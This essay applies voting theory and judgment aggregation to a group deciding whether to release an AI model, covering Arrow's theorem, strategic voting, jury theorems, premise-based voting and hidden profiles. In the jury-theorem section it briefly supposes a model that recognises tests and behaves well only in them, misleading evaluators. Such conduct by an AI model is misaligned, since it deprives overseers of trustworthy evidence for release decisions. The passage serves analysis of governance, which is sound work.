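Agenda control can survive open discussion, even though discussion gives members a chance to work out where the agenda is leading. In an experiment that Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed to make discussion and interaction easier, the agenda was still a predominant factor in the result. Members of a real controlling group have more ways to resist. They can refuse the chair's order of votes, ask their lawyers to read the questions first, or punish the chair at the next meeting. The experiments probably apply best to groups whose members are busy and accept whatever agenda the chief executive's office sends them.

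### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, asked whether any method of combining rankings could avoid such contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a method might have to meet:

- It works for every possible combination of the members' rankings. If ties are allowed, three members can rank three options in 2,197 combinations.
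- It always ranks the options from best to worst for the group, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts that option higher.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose every preference automatically becomes the group's preference.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. Social choice theorists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

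Arrow proved that no method meets all five when there are at least three options. The release dispute illustrates the main step of a standard proof. A set of members is decisive if the group must prefer one option to another whenever all of them do. The three members together are decisive, because the method respects unanimous preferences. If A and B are also decisive together, the group must prefer restriction to withholding, because both of them do. If the group ranks release above withholding, it agrees with A alone, because B and C prefer withholding. Otherwise, it must rank restriction above release and so agrees with B alone, because A and C prefer release. Either way, one member prevails over both others on a pair of options. By independence, that member would prevail on that pair whatever anyone thought of the remaining option.

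This power then extends to other pairs. Suppose the group ranks release above withholding whenever A does. Suppose also that A ranks release first, withholding second and restriction third, while B and C both rank withholding first. The group must rank release above withholding, because A does, and withholding above restriction, because all three members do. It must therefore rank release above restriction, however B and C rank those two. Repeating this argument gives A control over every pair, which makes A a dictator. In larger groups, the same reasoning narrows the set of decisive members to one.

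Arrow showed that every voting method that uses only rankings, ignoring how strongly members feel, fails for some combination of rankings. A method can still work well for nearly all the combinations that a particular group will ever have. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, take the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but that conclusion goes well beyond what the theorem shows.

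The independence condition is the most controversial, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surprisingly little has been said to justify it. Gerry Mackie objects that it excludes relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, for instance, the group's ranking of Bush and Gore could not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, another candidate. Iain McLean defends the condition because methods that violate it are easy to manipulate. In a controlling group, the strength of this defence depends on how much the members trust each other.

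Relaxing the demand for a full ranking has limited benefits. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, the only methods that meet Arrow's other conditions give power to an oligarchy. The group adopts any preference that all the oligarchs share, and it never ranks one option above another if any oligarch prefers the reverse. If every member of the controlling group is an oligarch, this is close to a unanimity rule. In the release dispute, all three options would tie, so the default would take effect.

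A dictator in Arrow's technical sense may have no real power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three in which one man always copies the vote of whoever sits nearest to him. He counts as a dictator because he is on the winning side of every majority vote, even though he only follows someone else.

### Gaining by a false ranking

A controlling group usually needs one decision rather than a complete ranking, but methods that only pick a winner have a different problem from the one Arrow identified. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks a single winner from the members' rankings without using chance, and could pick any of at least three options, then either one member always gets their favourite or there is some combination of rankings in which a member can get a better result by submitting a false one.

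Suppose A, B and C give their rankings to a secretary, who compares restriction with withholding and then compares the winner with release. If everyone ranks honestly, restriction beats withholding but loses to release, B's last choice. If B falsely ranks withholding first and restriction second, then withholding, B's true second choice, beats both restriction and release.

B can do this safely only by knowing C's ranking. If C ranked withholding first, restriction second and release third, as in the original version of the dispute, B's honest ranking would lead to restriction, B's favourite. The same false ranking would lead to withholding. Colleagues who have argued for weeks usually know each other's rankings, so strategic voting should be easier in a small group.

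It is also easier to detect. If B has argued for restriction for a month and then votes against it, A will notice and may be less willing to help B next time. This could deter members who expect to work together for years, but would do little to deter someone who thinks the current vote is the last important one. The theorem shows that a group cannot rule out opportunities to lie by counting rankings in a cleverer way, but it does not show how often those opportunities arise or how often people take them.

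### How often majorities contradict each other

Each of three members can rank three options without ties in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only if the members hold the three rankings in the table above, one each, or the reverse of those three rankings. Each set can be assigned to the members in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. If every combination is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. The chance rises with more members, and faster with more options.

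| Members | No option beats all others: three options | No option beats all others: four options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 17.5% |

These figures may be too high or too low for a real group, because its members' rankings are not random. Members who share a worldview tend to rank options alike, which makes cycles rarer. But when three members divide money by majority vote, a cycle is certain. If A and B agree to split the revenue equally and leave C nothing, C can offer A 60% and keep 40%. B can then offer C half and keep the other half. The offers can continue indefinitely, because whatever the division, two members can do better by taking the third member's share. A member can also create a cycle deliberately by proposing a new option.

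Cycles are also likely when a decision involves two scales at once, such as how many customers get access to a model and how many months of testing come first. A combination is stable if no majority would replace it with another, and game theorists call such a combination the core. Plott and Rogerson (1979) note in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* that the core predicts a committee's choice very well but usually does not exist. Without a core, a long series of majority votes can in theory lead to almost any outcome.

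Fiorina and Plott (1978), in a paper also titled *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested what people do in this position. Committees of five chose a point on a two-dimensional grid by majority vote. The experimenters fixed each member's preferences by assigning them a point and paying them more the closer the result was to it. When a core existed, it predicted the results better than rival models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When there was no core, the results were still more predictable than some of the theory had suggested. Committees playing for large payments behaved quite differently from those playing for small ones, which Fiorina and Plott took as a reason to doubt studies whose participants have little to gain or lose.

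Later experiments partly support this view. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, rewarded participants with something other than money and found that the core predicted committees' choices fairly accurately, both under simple majority rule and under a "closed" rule that limits which proposals members can make. But McKelvey and Ordeshook (1981), in *Experiments on the Core*, concluded that when members can talk freely, a committee's choice depends on more than whether a core exists. In their separate series of experiments where members could trade votes, fewer than half of the committees chose the core.

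Sauermann's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) may be the study closest to a controlling group's situation, because its committees made many decisions in succession. Sauermann reused two sets of preferences from Fiorina and Plott. As the experiment went on, the committees' decisions moved away from the core, and committees without a core behaved much like those with one. People who meet repeatedly may start to share gains or take turns, though these results alone do not prove this.

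Small committees therefore seem to reach decisions even when majority preferences contradict each other. This makes deadlock less of a worry, but the decisions may still be unfair, since a committee without a stable choice can settle on whatever the chair or the most determined members want. The experiments also gave each member fixed preferences, while members of a group that controls an AI system may change their minds as they learn more about it.

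### Options that lie on a line

In the original version of the dispute, C ranked restriction second. Release, restriction and withholding then lay on a line from most to least open, and every member had a favourite and liked options less the further they were from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of members have such "single-peaked" rankings, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median member, who has as many members on one side as on the other. Here the median member is B, so restriction wins.

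C's new ranking breaks the pattern because C prefers both ends of the line to the middle. Reordering the line does not help, because with three options the pattern requires that nobody rank the middle one last, and in the cycle each option is somebody's last choice. The dispute was about how open access should be, and C has in effect added a second question about who gains power from the model.

When rankings are single-peaked, adopting the median also removes the reason to lie. Suppose three members want one, three and six months of testing, and the group adopts the median, which is three. The member who wants six months gains nothing by asking for twelve, because the median is still three. Asking for less than three would move the result further from six.

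The median rule needs an extra vote when a group has an even number of members. Hervé Moulin suggested "phantom" voters, whose fixed votes the rule adds to the real ones. If a committee of two, like the one that handled safety at Anthropic in October 2026, adds a phantom vote for withholding, the median of the three votes is always the more cautious member's favourite. A phantom vote for release would select the less cautious member's favourite. The group would have to choose the phantom vote before any dispute arose, because that choice effectively decides who wins ties.

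This solution depends on single-peaked rankings, which a group cannot simply decide to have. Discussion may or may not produce them. The chair could insist that members vote only on openness, but then C's worry about concentrated power would not affect the result.

### Higher quotas and second chambers

A high enough quota prevents cycles however the members rank the options. With seven members and a quota of five, each winning majority leaves out at most two people. A cycle among three options needs three such majorities, which together leave out at most six people, so at least one member must belong to all three. That member would have to prefer release to restriction, restriction to withholding, and withholding to release, which no consistent person does. With a quota of four, each majority can leave out three people, so the three majorities need not share a member and a cycle is possible.

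The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning majorities that can have no member in common. Cycles are impossible if there are fewer options than this number.

| Quota out of seven | Nakamura number | Options the group can consider without risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | none | any number |

MacAskill's proposed consortium would require six of its nine founding members to agree on major decisions. That quota alone would not prevent cycles. If three founders rank the options ABC, three rank them BCA and three rank them CAB, then six prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. This can happen because no founder belongs to all three majorities. The consortium's unequal votes prevent it, because no group can reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States. The United States would have to belong to all three majorities,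 and it cannot do so if it ranks the options consistently. A veto for any one member has the same effect.

But a higher quota does not remove the chair's power over the agenda. Suppose that three of seven members have A's ranking, two have B's and two have C's, and that the model is currently withheld and any change needs five votes. A direct proposal to release it would get only three votes. But five members would vote to move from withholding to restriction, and five would then vote to move from restriction to release. The group would end up with full release, although four of the seven members prefer withholding. A group could guard against this by comparing the final proposal with the original default before acting.

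A second decision-making body can also make cycles less likely. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues studied this in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, using forty groups of six people who chose among policies on two scales. Requiring majorities in two chambers makes a core more likely to exist, even when one chamber voting alone would have none. For example, suppose A, B and C form one body and a separate safety board unanimously ranks restriction first, withholding second and release third. The board would block any move away from restriction, so restriction would be stable. As with a high quota, the group may then be unable to leave a bad default.

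### When the rankings cannot decide

In the release dispute, no rule that treats all members equally and all options equally can pick a winner from the rankings alone. If release is replaced with restriction, restriction with withholding, and withholding with release throughout the table, A gets B's old ranking, B gets C's and C gets A's. The group still has the same three rankings, so a rule that treats members equally must give the same result as before. But if release won before, a rule that treats options equally must now pick restriction, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a win for either of the other options, so the rule can only declare a tie.

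When majority preferences form a cycle, the group needs something else to settle the choice, such as a privileged option, a member with a casting vote, information about how strongly members feel, or chance. The group can adopt any option that beats all the others in pairwise votes, and use a reserve rule only when none does. The Schulze method, which one AI mediator uses to rank its draft statements, works on this principle. Most common rules give the same result for the original version of the dispute, but they can disagree once there is a cycle.

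| Rule | Original dispute | Dispute with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise honest votes | restrict | last option on the agenda |
| Unanimity | default | default |
| Approval voting, each member approving two | restrict | three-way tie |
| Borda count | restrict | three-way tie |
| Favourite of a random member | one in three for each option | one in three for each option |

In score voting, each member gives every option a number, and the option with the highest total wins. The scores below are consistent with the rankings that produced the cycle.

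| | Release | Restrict | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 16 |
| Median | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Restriction wins because A finds it nearly as good as release, which the rankings could not show. The group can also compare the options' median scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions when the number of members is odd, if those conditions are restated in terms of grades instead of rankings. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that letting voters call options good or bad "changes the nature of voting".

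Scores mean little unless members use the scale in the same way, and one member's 8 may be another's 5. Michael Morreau showed that if people's standards for giving a grade can differ enough, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a problem much like Arrow's returns. Members can also exaggerate their scores without misstating their rankings. If C does this by raising the score for release from 3 to 9, release wins under both totals and medians, and C avoids restriction.

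In approval voting, each member approves every option they find acceptable. The method is simple and suits groups looking for an option most members can accept. But the same rankings can produce different winners depending on how many options each member approves. In the cycle, if A approves both release and restriction while B and C approve only their favourites, restriction wins. If only B approves a second choice, withholding wins, and if only C does, release wins.

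The Borda count gives points for position in each member's ranking, such as two for first place, one for second and none for last. It tends to select compromises that many people find acceptable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in common methods of training AI on human feedback, and mentions the classic criticism that this tendency favours bland options over distinctive ones.

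Near-duplicate options can change the result of a Borda count. In the cycle, all three options tie with three points each. Suppose B now proposes a second version of restricted release that is almost identical to the first but slightly worse in everyone's opinion. With four options worth three, two, one and zero points, the first version gets six points, release five, withholding four and the second version three. B's favourite now wins because B added an option that everyone ranks below it. A or C could do the same with a second version of their own favourite, so a group that uses the Borda count needs a rule about who can add options.

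Dishonest rankings can make everyone worse off under the Borda count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four options, here called W, X, Y and Z. An option gets four points from each voter who ranks it first, three for second, two for third and one for last. One voter prefers them in the order W, X, Y, Z, and the other two prefer X, W, Y, Z. If all three rank honestly, X beats W by 11 points to 10. If the first voter falsely moves X to last place, W wins by 10 points to 9. If the other two retaliate by moving W to last place, X and Y tie with nine points each. The group may then end up with Y, which all three voters like less than both W and X.

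If the group picks one member at random and adopts that member's favourite option, nobody can gain by lying about their favourite. Holding pairwise votes in a random order stops the chair from choosing the result, but in a cycle it gives each option a one-in-three chance, the same odds as picking a member at random.

However, a lottery can fail to select a good compromise. Suppose that in the original dispute A and C each value their favourite at 1, restriction at 0.9 and their worst option at 0. The lottery is worth about 0.63 to each of them, but adopting restriction for certain is worth 0.9. Restriction is B's favourite, so all three members would do better by adopting it than by holding the lottery. A lottery may be reasonable for dividing up early access or choosing who chairs a meeting, but it is much harder to defend for an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights.

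## Voting on questions of fact and on linked questions

A vote on whether to release a model often depends on a question of fact, such as whether the model could attack a power grid without human help. When members disagree about such a question, it matters how often the voting rule leads the group to the right answer, as well as whether the rule is fair.

"Is the model safe enough to release?" combines a question of fact with a value judgment. The group can separate the two by agreeing in advance to withhold any model that could attack a power grid unaided. It then only has to decide whether this model could do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous, not that it has no correct answer.

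### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that all members have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members make mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one, provided both have an odd number of members, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

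In a group of seven, the majority is right if at least four members are. If each member is right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly k members are right is C(7,k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(7,k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of seven. This comes to 29.0% for four, 26.1% for five, 13.1% for six and 2.8% for seven, or 71.0% in total.

| Members | Majority is right if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each member is right 40% of the time |
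|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If members are right less than half the time, the group would do better to let one member decide than to vote. People whose judgement is good in general can still be wrong more often than right on a particular kind of question. For example, a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could mislead most of the people who read the results.

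A member can also be accurate overall but fail to detect dangerous models. If nine out of ten models are safe, a member who calls every model safe is right 90% of the time, but seven such members would never catch a dangerous one. The most common modern version of the theorem therefore requires members to be right more than half the time both when the model is safe and when it is dangerous.

Adding less competent members can make a group less accurate. A specialist who is right 80% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, since that group is right only 74% of the time. If the colleagues are each right 70% of the time, the group is right 83% of the time and does better than the specialist alone.

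### Shared evidence and shared advisers

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe it as "notoriously violated". Even a secret ballot cannot prevent the mistakes that voters make because they rely on the same evaluation.

Suppose an evaluation supports the right answer 80% of the time and misleads the members the other 20%. Each member is right 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, or 62% overall. A majority vote of seven members is then right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for seven independent members of the same accuracy. Even with thousands of members, the majority would be right only about 80% of the time, because it would almost always be wrong when the evaluation was misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general result of this kind, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still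 be wrong.

An AI adviser that all members consult can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which each member copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. In the table below, the leader is an AI adviser without a vote, and each of the seven members is right 60% of the time when judging alone.

| How often each member copies the adviser | Majority is right if the adviser is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if the adviser is right 80% of the time |
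|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 71% |
| 25% | 68% | 78% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% |
| Always | 60% | 80% |

If the adviser is no better than the members, copying it loses the accuracy the group gains from having seven of them. A better adviser helps, but the group is then no more accurate than the adviser. The members could do slightly better by writing down their own answers before seeing the adviser's, then following the more accurate adviser unless at least six of the seven had disagreed with it. They would then be right 82% of the time, provided that the adviser's errors were independent of theirs. These figures are invented, and a real group could estimate its own only by recording how often the adviser and the members had been right.

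When members may share a source of error, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. *When Consensus Acquits* makes this argument about courts whose judges may have been under someone else's control. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with the AI adviser so that all seven members vote to release a model whether or not it is safe. Otherwise, the members judge independently and are right 60% of the time. Safe and dangerous models are equally common. If the members vote six to one for release, the probability that the model is safe is 88%. If they vote seven to none, it is only 55%, because tampering is the more likely explanation for the agreement.

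### How a unanimity rule can backfire

Requiring unanimity can also make agreement less informative even without tampering. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed how this could happen in juries that must be unanimous to convict. The same reasoning applies to a controlling group that must be unanimous to release a model, where releasing a dangerous model corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

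Suppose a model can be released only if all seven members vote for it. Each member has tested it separately, and one member, B, has results suggesting that it is dangerous. B's vote matters only if the other six all vote for release. If those six are voting honestly, their results were all favourable. When each member's tests are right 70% of the time and safe and dangerous models are equally common, six favourable results and one unfavourable one make the odds 69 to one that the model is safe. B should therefore vote for release despite these results, even though B has the same aims as everyone else. But the others can reason in the same way, and then their votes no longer reflect their test results.

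The solution is an equilibrium, in which no member can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Members with favourable results always vote for release, and members with unfavourable results do so with probability s. A member therefore votes for release with probability g = 0.7 + 0.3s if the model is safe and d = 0.3 + 0.7s if it is dangerous. If wrongful releases and wrongful delays are equally bad, a member with an unfavourable result is willing to vote either way only when six votes for release offset that result, so (g/d)⁶ = 0.7/0.3. This gives s ≈ 0.70, so members with unfavourable results still vote for release about 70% of the time.

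| Members | Majority rule: dangerous model released | Unanimity, honest votes: dangerous model released | Unanimity, strategic votes: dangerous model released | Unanimity, strategic votes: safe model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2.7% | 14% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.2% | 18% | 49% |
| 7 | 13% | 0.02% | 19% | 48% |

When members vote strategically, a group that requires unanimity to release a model becomes more likely to release a dangerous one as it grows, just as Feddersen and Pesendorfer warned that larger juries could become more likely to convict the innocent. With majority rule, a group of five or seven is less likely to release a dangerous model or withhold a safe one. It withholds a safe model 16% of the time with five members and 13% with seven.

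The result depends on how members weigh the two mistakes. If all seven consider a wrongful release more than 69 times as bad as a wrongful delay, B should vote against release even if everyone else's tests were favourable. Members can then vote honestly, and the unanimity rule works as intended. (Above about 377 times, even seven favourable results would not justify a release.)

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory in the laboratory. Groups of three or six people voted as a jury would, with either a majority or a unanimous vote needed to convict, and some groups could talk before voting. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, groups using the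 unanimity rule produced fewer wrongful convictions than groups using majority rule. One likely reason is that a single vote to acquit prevents a unanimous conviction, so a few people who vote honestly rather than strategically can protect many innocent defendants.

The experiment is better evidence that people vote strategically than that a controlling group should avoid unanimity. Each participant had private information, whereas members of a controlling group can show each other their test results instead of guessing them from votes. Whether they share results may depend on the voting rule. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions hold when members vote one after another, so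 in theory sequential voting does not solve the problem.

### Majorities that accept the reasons and reject the conclusion

Release decisions often depend on several questions of fact. Suppose A, B and C agree that they should release a model if and only if its safety tests are reliable and its safeguards against misuse hold.

| Member | Are the tests reliable? | Do the safeguards hold? | Release? |
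|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent but the majority's are not, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. It arises here because a different pair of members accepts each premise, and only A accepts both. Each member can hold one of four positions on the two premises, so three members have 64 possible combinations, six of which produce the dilemma. If all combinations were equally likely, it would occur about 9% of the time.

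Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A court might have to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. If three judges split as A, B and C do, the defendant wins when they vote on liability but loses when they vote on each issue separately.

When a decision depends on three or more premises, majority votes on the premises can support a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They think the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim has majority support but all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

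### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem concerns any procedure that turns members' judgments on linked claims into judgments for the group. The claims include at least two that are logically independent, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The theorem shows that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

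- It works for every combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and logically consistent.
- It is anonymous, so the result does not depend on which member holds which view.
- It is systematic, so it decides every claim in the same way. If the same members accept two claims, the group must accept both or reject both.
- The group's judgments are complete and consistent, and they include everything that logically follows from them.

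The release dispute proves the theorem for a group of three. If a procedure is anonymous and systematic, its result for any claim depends only on how many members accept it. Two members accept that the tests are reliable, two accept that the safeguards hold, and two deny that both are true. Each statement has two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. It cannot accept all three, because they contradict each other. If it rejects all three, it rejects the denial, so it must accept that the tests are reliable and the safeguards hold. But it has also rejected each of those claims, which is a contradiction.

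The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding pairs of members, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither. In an even group, half the members could accept that both premises are true while the other half deny it. The procedure would then have to either accept both the claim and its denial or reject both. The theorem resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings, and *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares the two.

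A group has to relax at least one of the conditions. Majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, for each claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. If C rejected both premises, the order A, B, C would work, and the group would adopt the judgments of B, the median member, that the tests are reliable but the safeguards do not hold. A group cannot count on this pattern, just as it cannot count on single-peaked rankings. It could instead give up anonymity by letting the chair settle contradictions, perhaps with a right of appeal.

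A high quota can prevent contradictions, but it can leave some questions unanswered. With k claims, the group's judgments stay consistent if it accepts or rejects a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of the members agree. For the three claims about the tests, the safeguards and the release, more than two-thirds must agree, which is at least five members out of seven. If neither side reaches five votes on the release, the default takes effect.

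### Voting on premises, on the conclusion or in sequence

The most practical solution is usually to vote on only some of the claims. In premise-based voting, the group votes on the tests and the safeguards, and those results determine whether it releases the model. In conclusion-based voting, it votes only on release and takes no position on the reasons. In the dispute between A, B and C, premise-based voting leads to release, while conclusion-based voting prevents it.

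Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, report an argument from the jury theorem that premise-based voting is more likely to reach the right conclusion. In a group of seven, whether this holds depends on how accurate the members are. The figures below assume that members judge independently and that each premise is equally likely to be true or false, regardless of whether the other is true.

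| How accurate members are on each premise, and what they vote on | Correctly releases when both premises are true | Correctly withholds when at least one is false | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, premises | 50% | 83% | 75% |
| 60%, conclusion | 22% | 95% | 77% |
| 70%, premises | 76% | 92% | 88% |
| 70%, conclusion | 48% | 97% | 85% |

Voting on the conclusion is more cautious because a member votes for release only if they accept both premises. A group that fears wrongful releases much more than delays could reasonably prefer this method even when it is less accurate overall. But if the group withholds the model without giving reasons, the developers may not know whether to improve the tests or the safeguards.

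Premise-based voting is also easier to manipulate. B believes that the tests are reliable but opposes release because the safeguards are weak. If B dishonestly votes that the tests are unreliable, B and C together defeat that premise and prevent the release. Dietrich and List call members who care only about the final decision "outcome-oriented". If all members are outcome-oriented, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion lead to the same results in equilibrium, because members vote on the premises in whatever way serves their preferred conclusion. Members vote honestly on the premises only if they care more about the group's reasons being right than about the final decision.

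Under conclusion-based voting, members take a single yes-or-no majority vote, and no member gains by voting falsely. But whoever chooses the procedure can still manipulate the outcome. A chair who knows the members' views can secure a release by asking for votes on the premises, or prevent one by asking for a vote on the conclusion. A group should therefore choose its procedure before members reveal their views.

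Groups often vote on linked questions at different times and treat earlier decisions as binding. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. When A, B and C vote this way, the earlier results logically settle the last question in place of a vote, so the order of the votes determines the outcome.

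| Order of votes | Tests reliable? | Safeguards hold? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests, safeguards, release | yes | yes | yes, because of earlier votes |
| release, tests, safeguards | yes | no, because of earlier votes | no |
| release, safeguards, tests | no, because of earlier votes | yes | no |

The order of the votes can therefore affect what the group officially believes as well as what it does. If the group votes on release first and the tests second, it will record that the safeguards fail, even though two of the three members think they hold.

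A member can exploit this too. Suppose the group uses that order and has already voted against release. A thinks the developers could replace the tests faster than they could rebuild the safeguards. A can falsely vote that the tests are unreliable and join C to reject them. The group is then free to accept the safeguards, and the developers start work on replacing the tests. The group can limit such tactics by reopening earlier votes whenever they conflict with a new one, although an opponent of the final decision could use the same rule to cause delay.

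### Averaging probabilities

Members can also report probabilities instead of voting yes or no. If A, B and C were certain of their answers in the release dispute, their average probabilities would be 2/3 that the tests are reliable, 2/3 that the safeguards hold and 1/3 that both are true. These averages are consistent with each other, but the group would still have to decide whether a probability of 1/3 is high enough for release.

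There are several ways to average probabilities, and the choice can change the group's decision. In the earlier dispute over the chance of a serious accident, A's estimate was 1% and C's was 10%, and both would accept a risk below 3%. Suppose B accepts the same limit and puts the chance at 2%. Linear averaging adds the three probabilities and divides by three, which gives 4.3%. Logarithmic averaging uses odds, meaning the probability of an accident divided by the probability of no accident. Multiplying the odds of 1/99, 2/98 and 10/90 and taking the cube root gives about 0.028, or a probability of 2.8%. The group would therefore withhold the model under linear averaging and release it under logarithmic averaging.

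Members can manipulate both methods by exaggerating.

| Reports from A, B and C | Linear average | Logarithmic average |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 10% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.01%, 2%, 10% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| 1%, 2%, 50% | 17.7% | 5.6% |

Linear averaging gives a lot of influence to a member who exaggerates a small risk, while logarithmic averaging gives more to one who understates it. A member who reports zero forces the logarithmic average to zero, whatever the others report. This makes logarithmic averaging a poor choice for estimating the risk of rare disasters unless the group sets a minimum for the estimates it will accept.

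Logarithmic averaging has the advantage of giving the same result whether members update their own estimates on new evidence before averaging or update the average afterwards. Suppose the members see a test result that is three times as likely if the model will cause an accident as if it will not, so each member should triple their odds. The logarithmic average is then 7.9% either way. The linear average is 11.2% if they update first and 12.0% if they average first, so the timing of a meeting could affect a close decision. Linear averaging is simpler when a risk has separate parts. If members estimate the chances of two accidents that cannot both happen, adding the two linear averages gives the same total as averaging each member's total. Logarithmic averages generally do not add up this way.

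Neither method accounts for where the estimates come from. Suppose A, B and C each thought there was a 50% chance that a model was dangerous, and each then ran an independent test that raised their estimate to 80%, or odds of four to one. Together the three tests imply odds of 64 to one, or about 98%, but both averages are still 80%. If all three had instead read the same test report, 80% would be the right answer. The group can tell these cases apart only if its members explain what their estimates are based on.

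## Deliberation before the decision

When members explain what their views are based on before a vote, they may learn facts they lacked, rank the options differently, or think of a new option, such as releasing a model only to hospitals. Those who lose the vote may also accept the result more readily. A discussion can achieve some of these benefits without the others. For example, a friendly meeting might leave everyone content with a decision that ignores the only relevant test result.

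### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three members have between them eleven equally important findings about a model. Seven suggest that it is dangerous and four that it is safe. All three members know the four reassuring findings and one of the warnings, and each also knows two warnings that nobody else has. Each member therefore sees four reasons to release the model and three to withhold it, although the group has seven reasons to withhold it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. If the members shared all their findings, they would all switch from favoring release to favoring withholding the model.

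Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, use the same distribution of facts to explain why members often fail to do this. A fact is more likely to come up when more members know it, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. If each member who knows a finding has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a finding that all three know comes up 66% of the time, but a warning that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, each member then hears about 1.2 of the four warnings they lacked, and ends up with 4.2 reasons to withhold the model and four to release it. If members who lean towards release mention warnings only half as often, each ends up with an average of 3.6 reasons to withhold it, and they still favour release. In a group of seven, a finding that everyone knows would come up 92% of the time, but one that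 only a single member knows would still come up 30% of the time.

To test their account, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president, X, Y and Z. X was the strongest, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Y and Z each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad. Some groups read everything about all three candidates. In other groups, each student saw only two of X's good points but all four bad ones, and all four of Y's good points but only one bad one. In a third set of groups, the partial descriptions made Y look best to two students and Z to the other two. Between them, the members of each group had all the facts, and the experimenters warned them that their colleagues might have different information.

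| What the students read | Students who preferred X before discussion | Groups that chose X |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Partial descriptions that favoured Y | 25% | 24% |
| Partial descriptions that favoured Y for half the group and Z for the other half | 21% | 12% |

Discussion reinforced the students' first impressions. Of the 25 groups where three students began with the same favourite, 24 chose that candidate. Only seven groups with partial descriptions chose X, and all seven included at least two students who had favoured X from the start. After the discussion, students with partial descriptions remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read about, but not significantly more of the bad points that others in their group could have told them.

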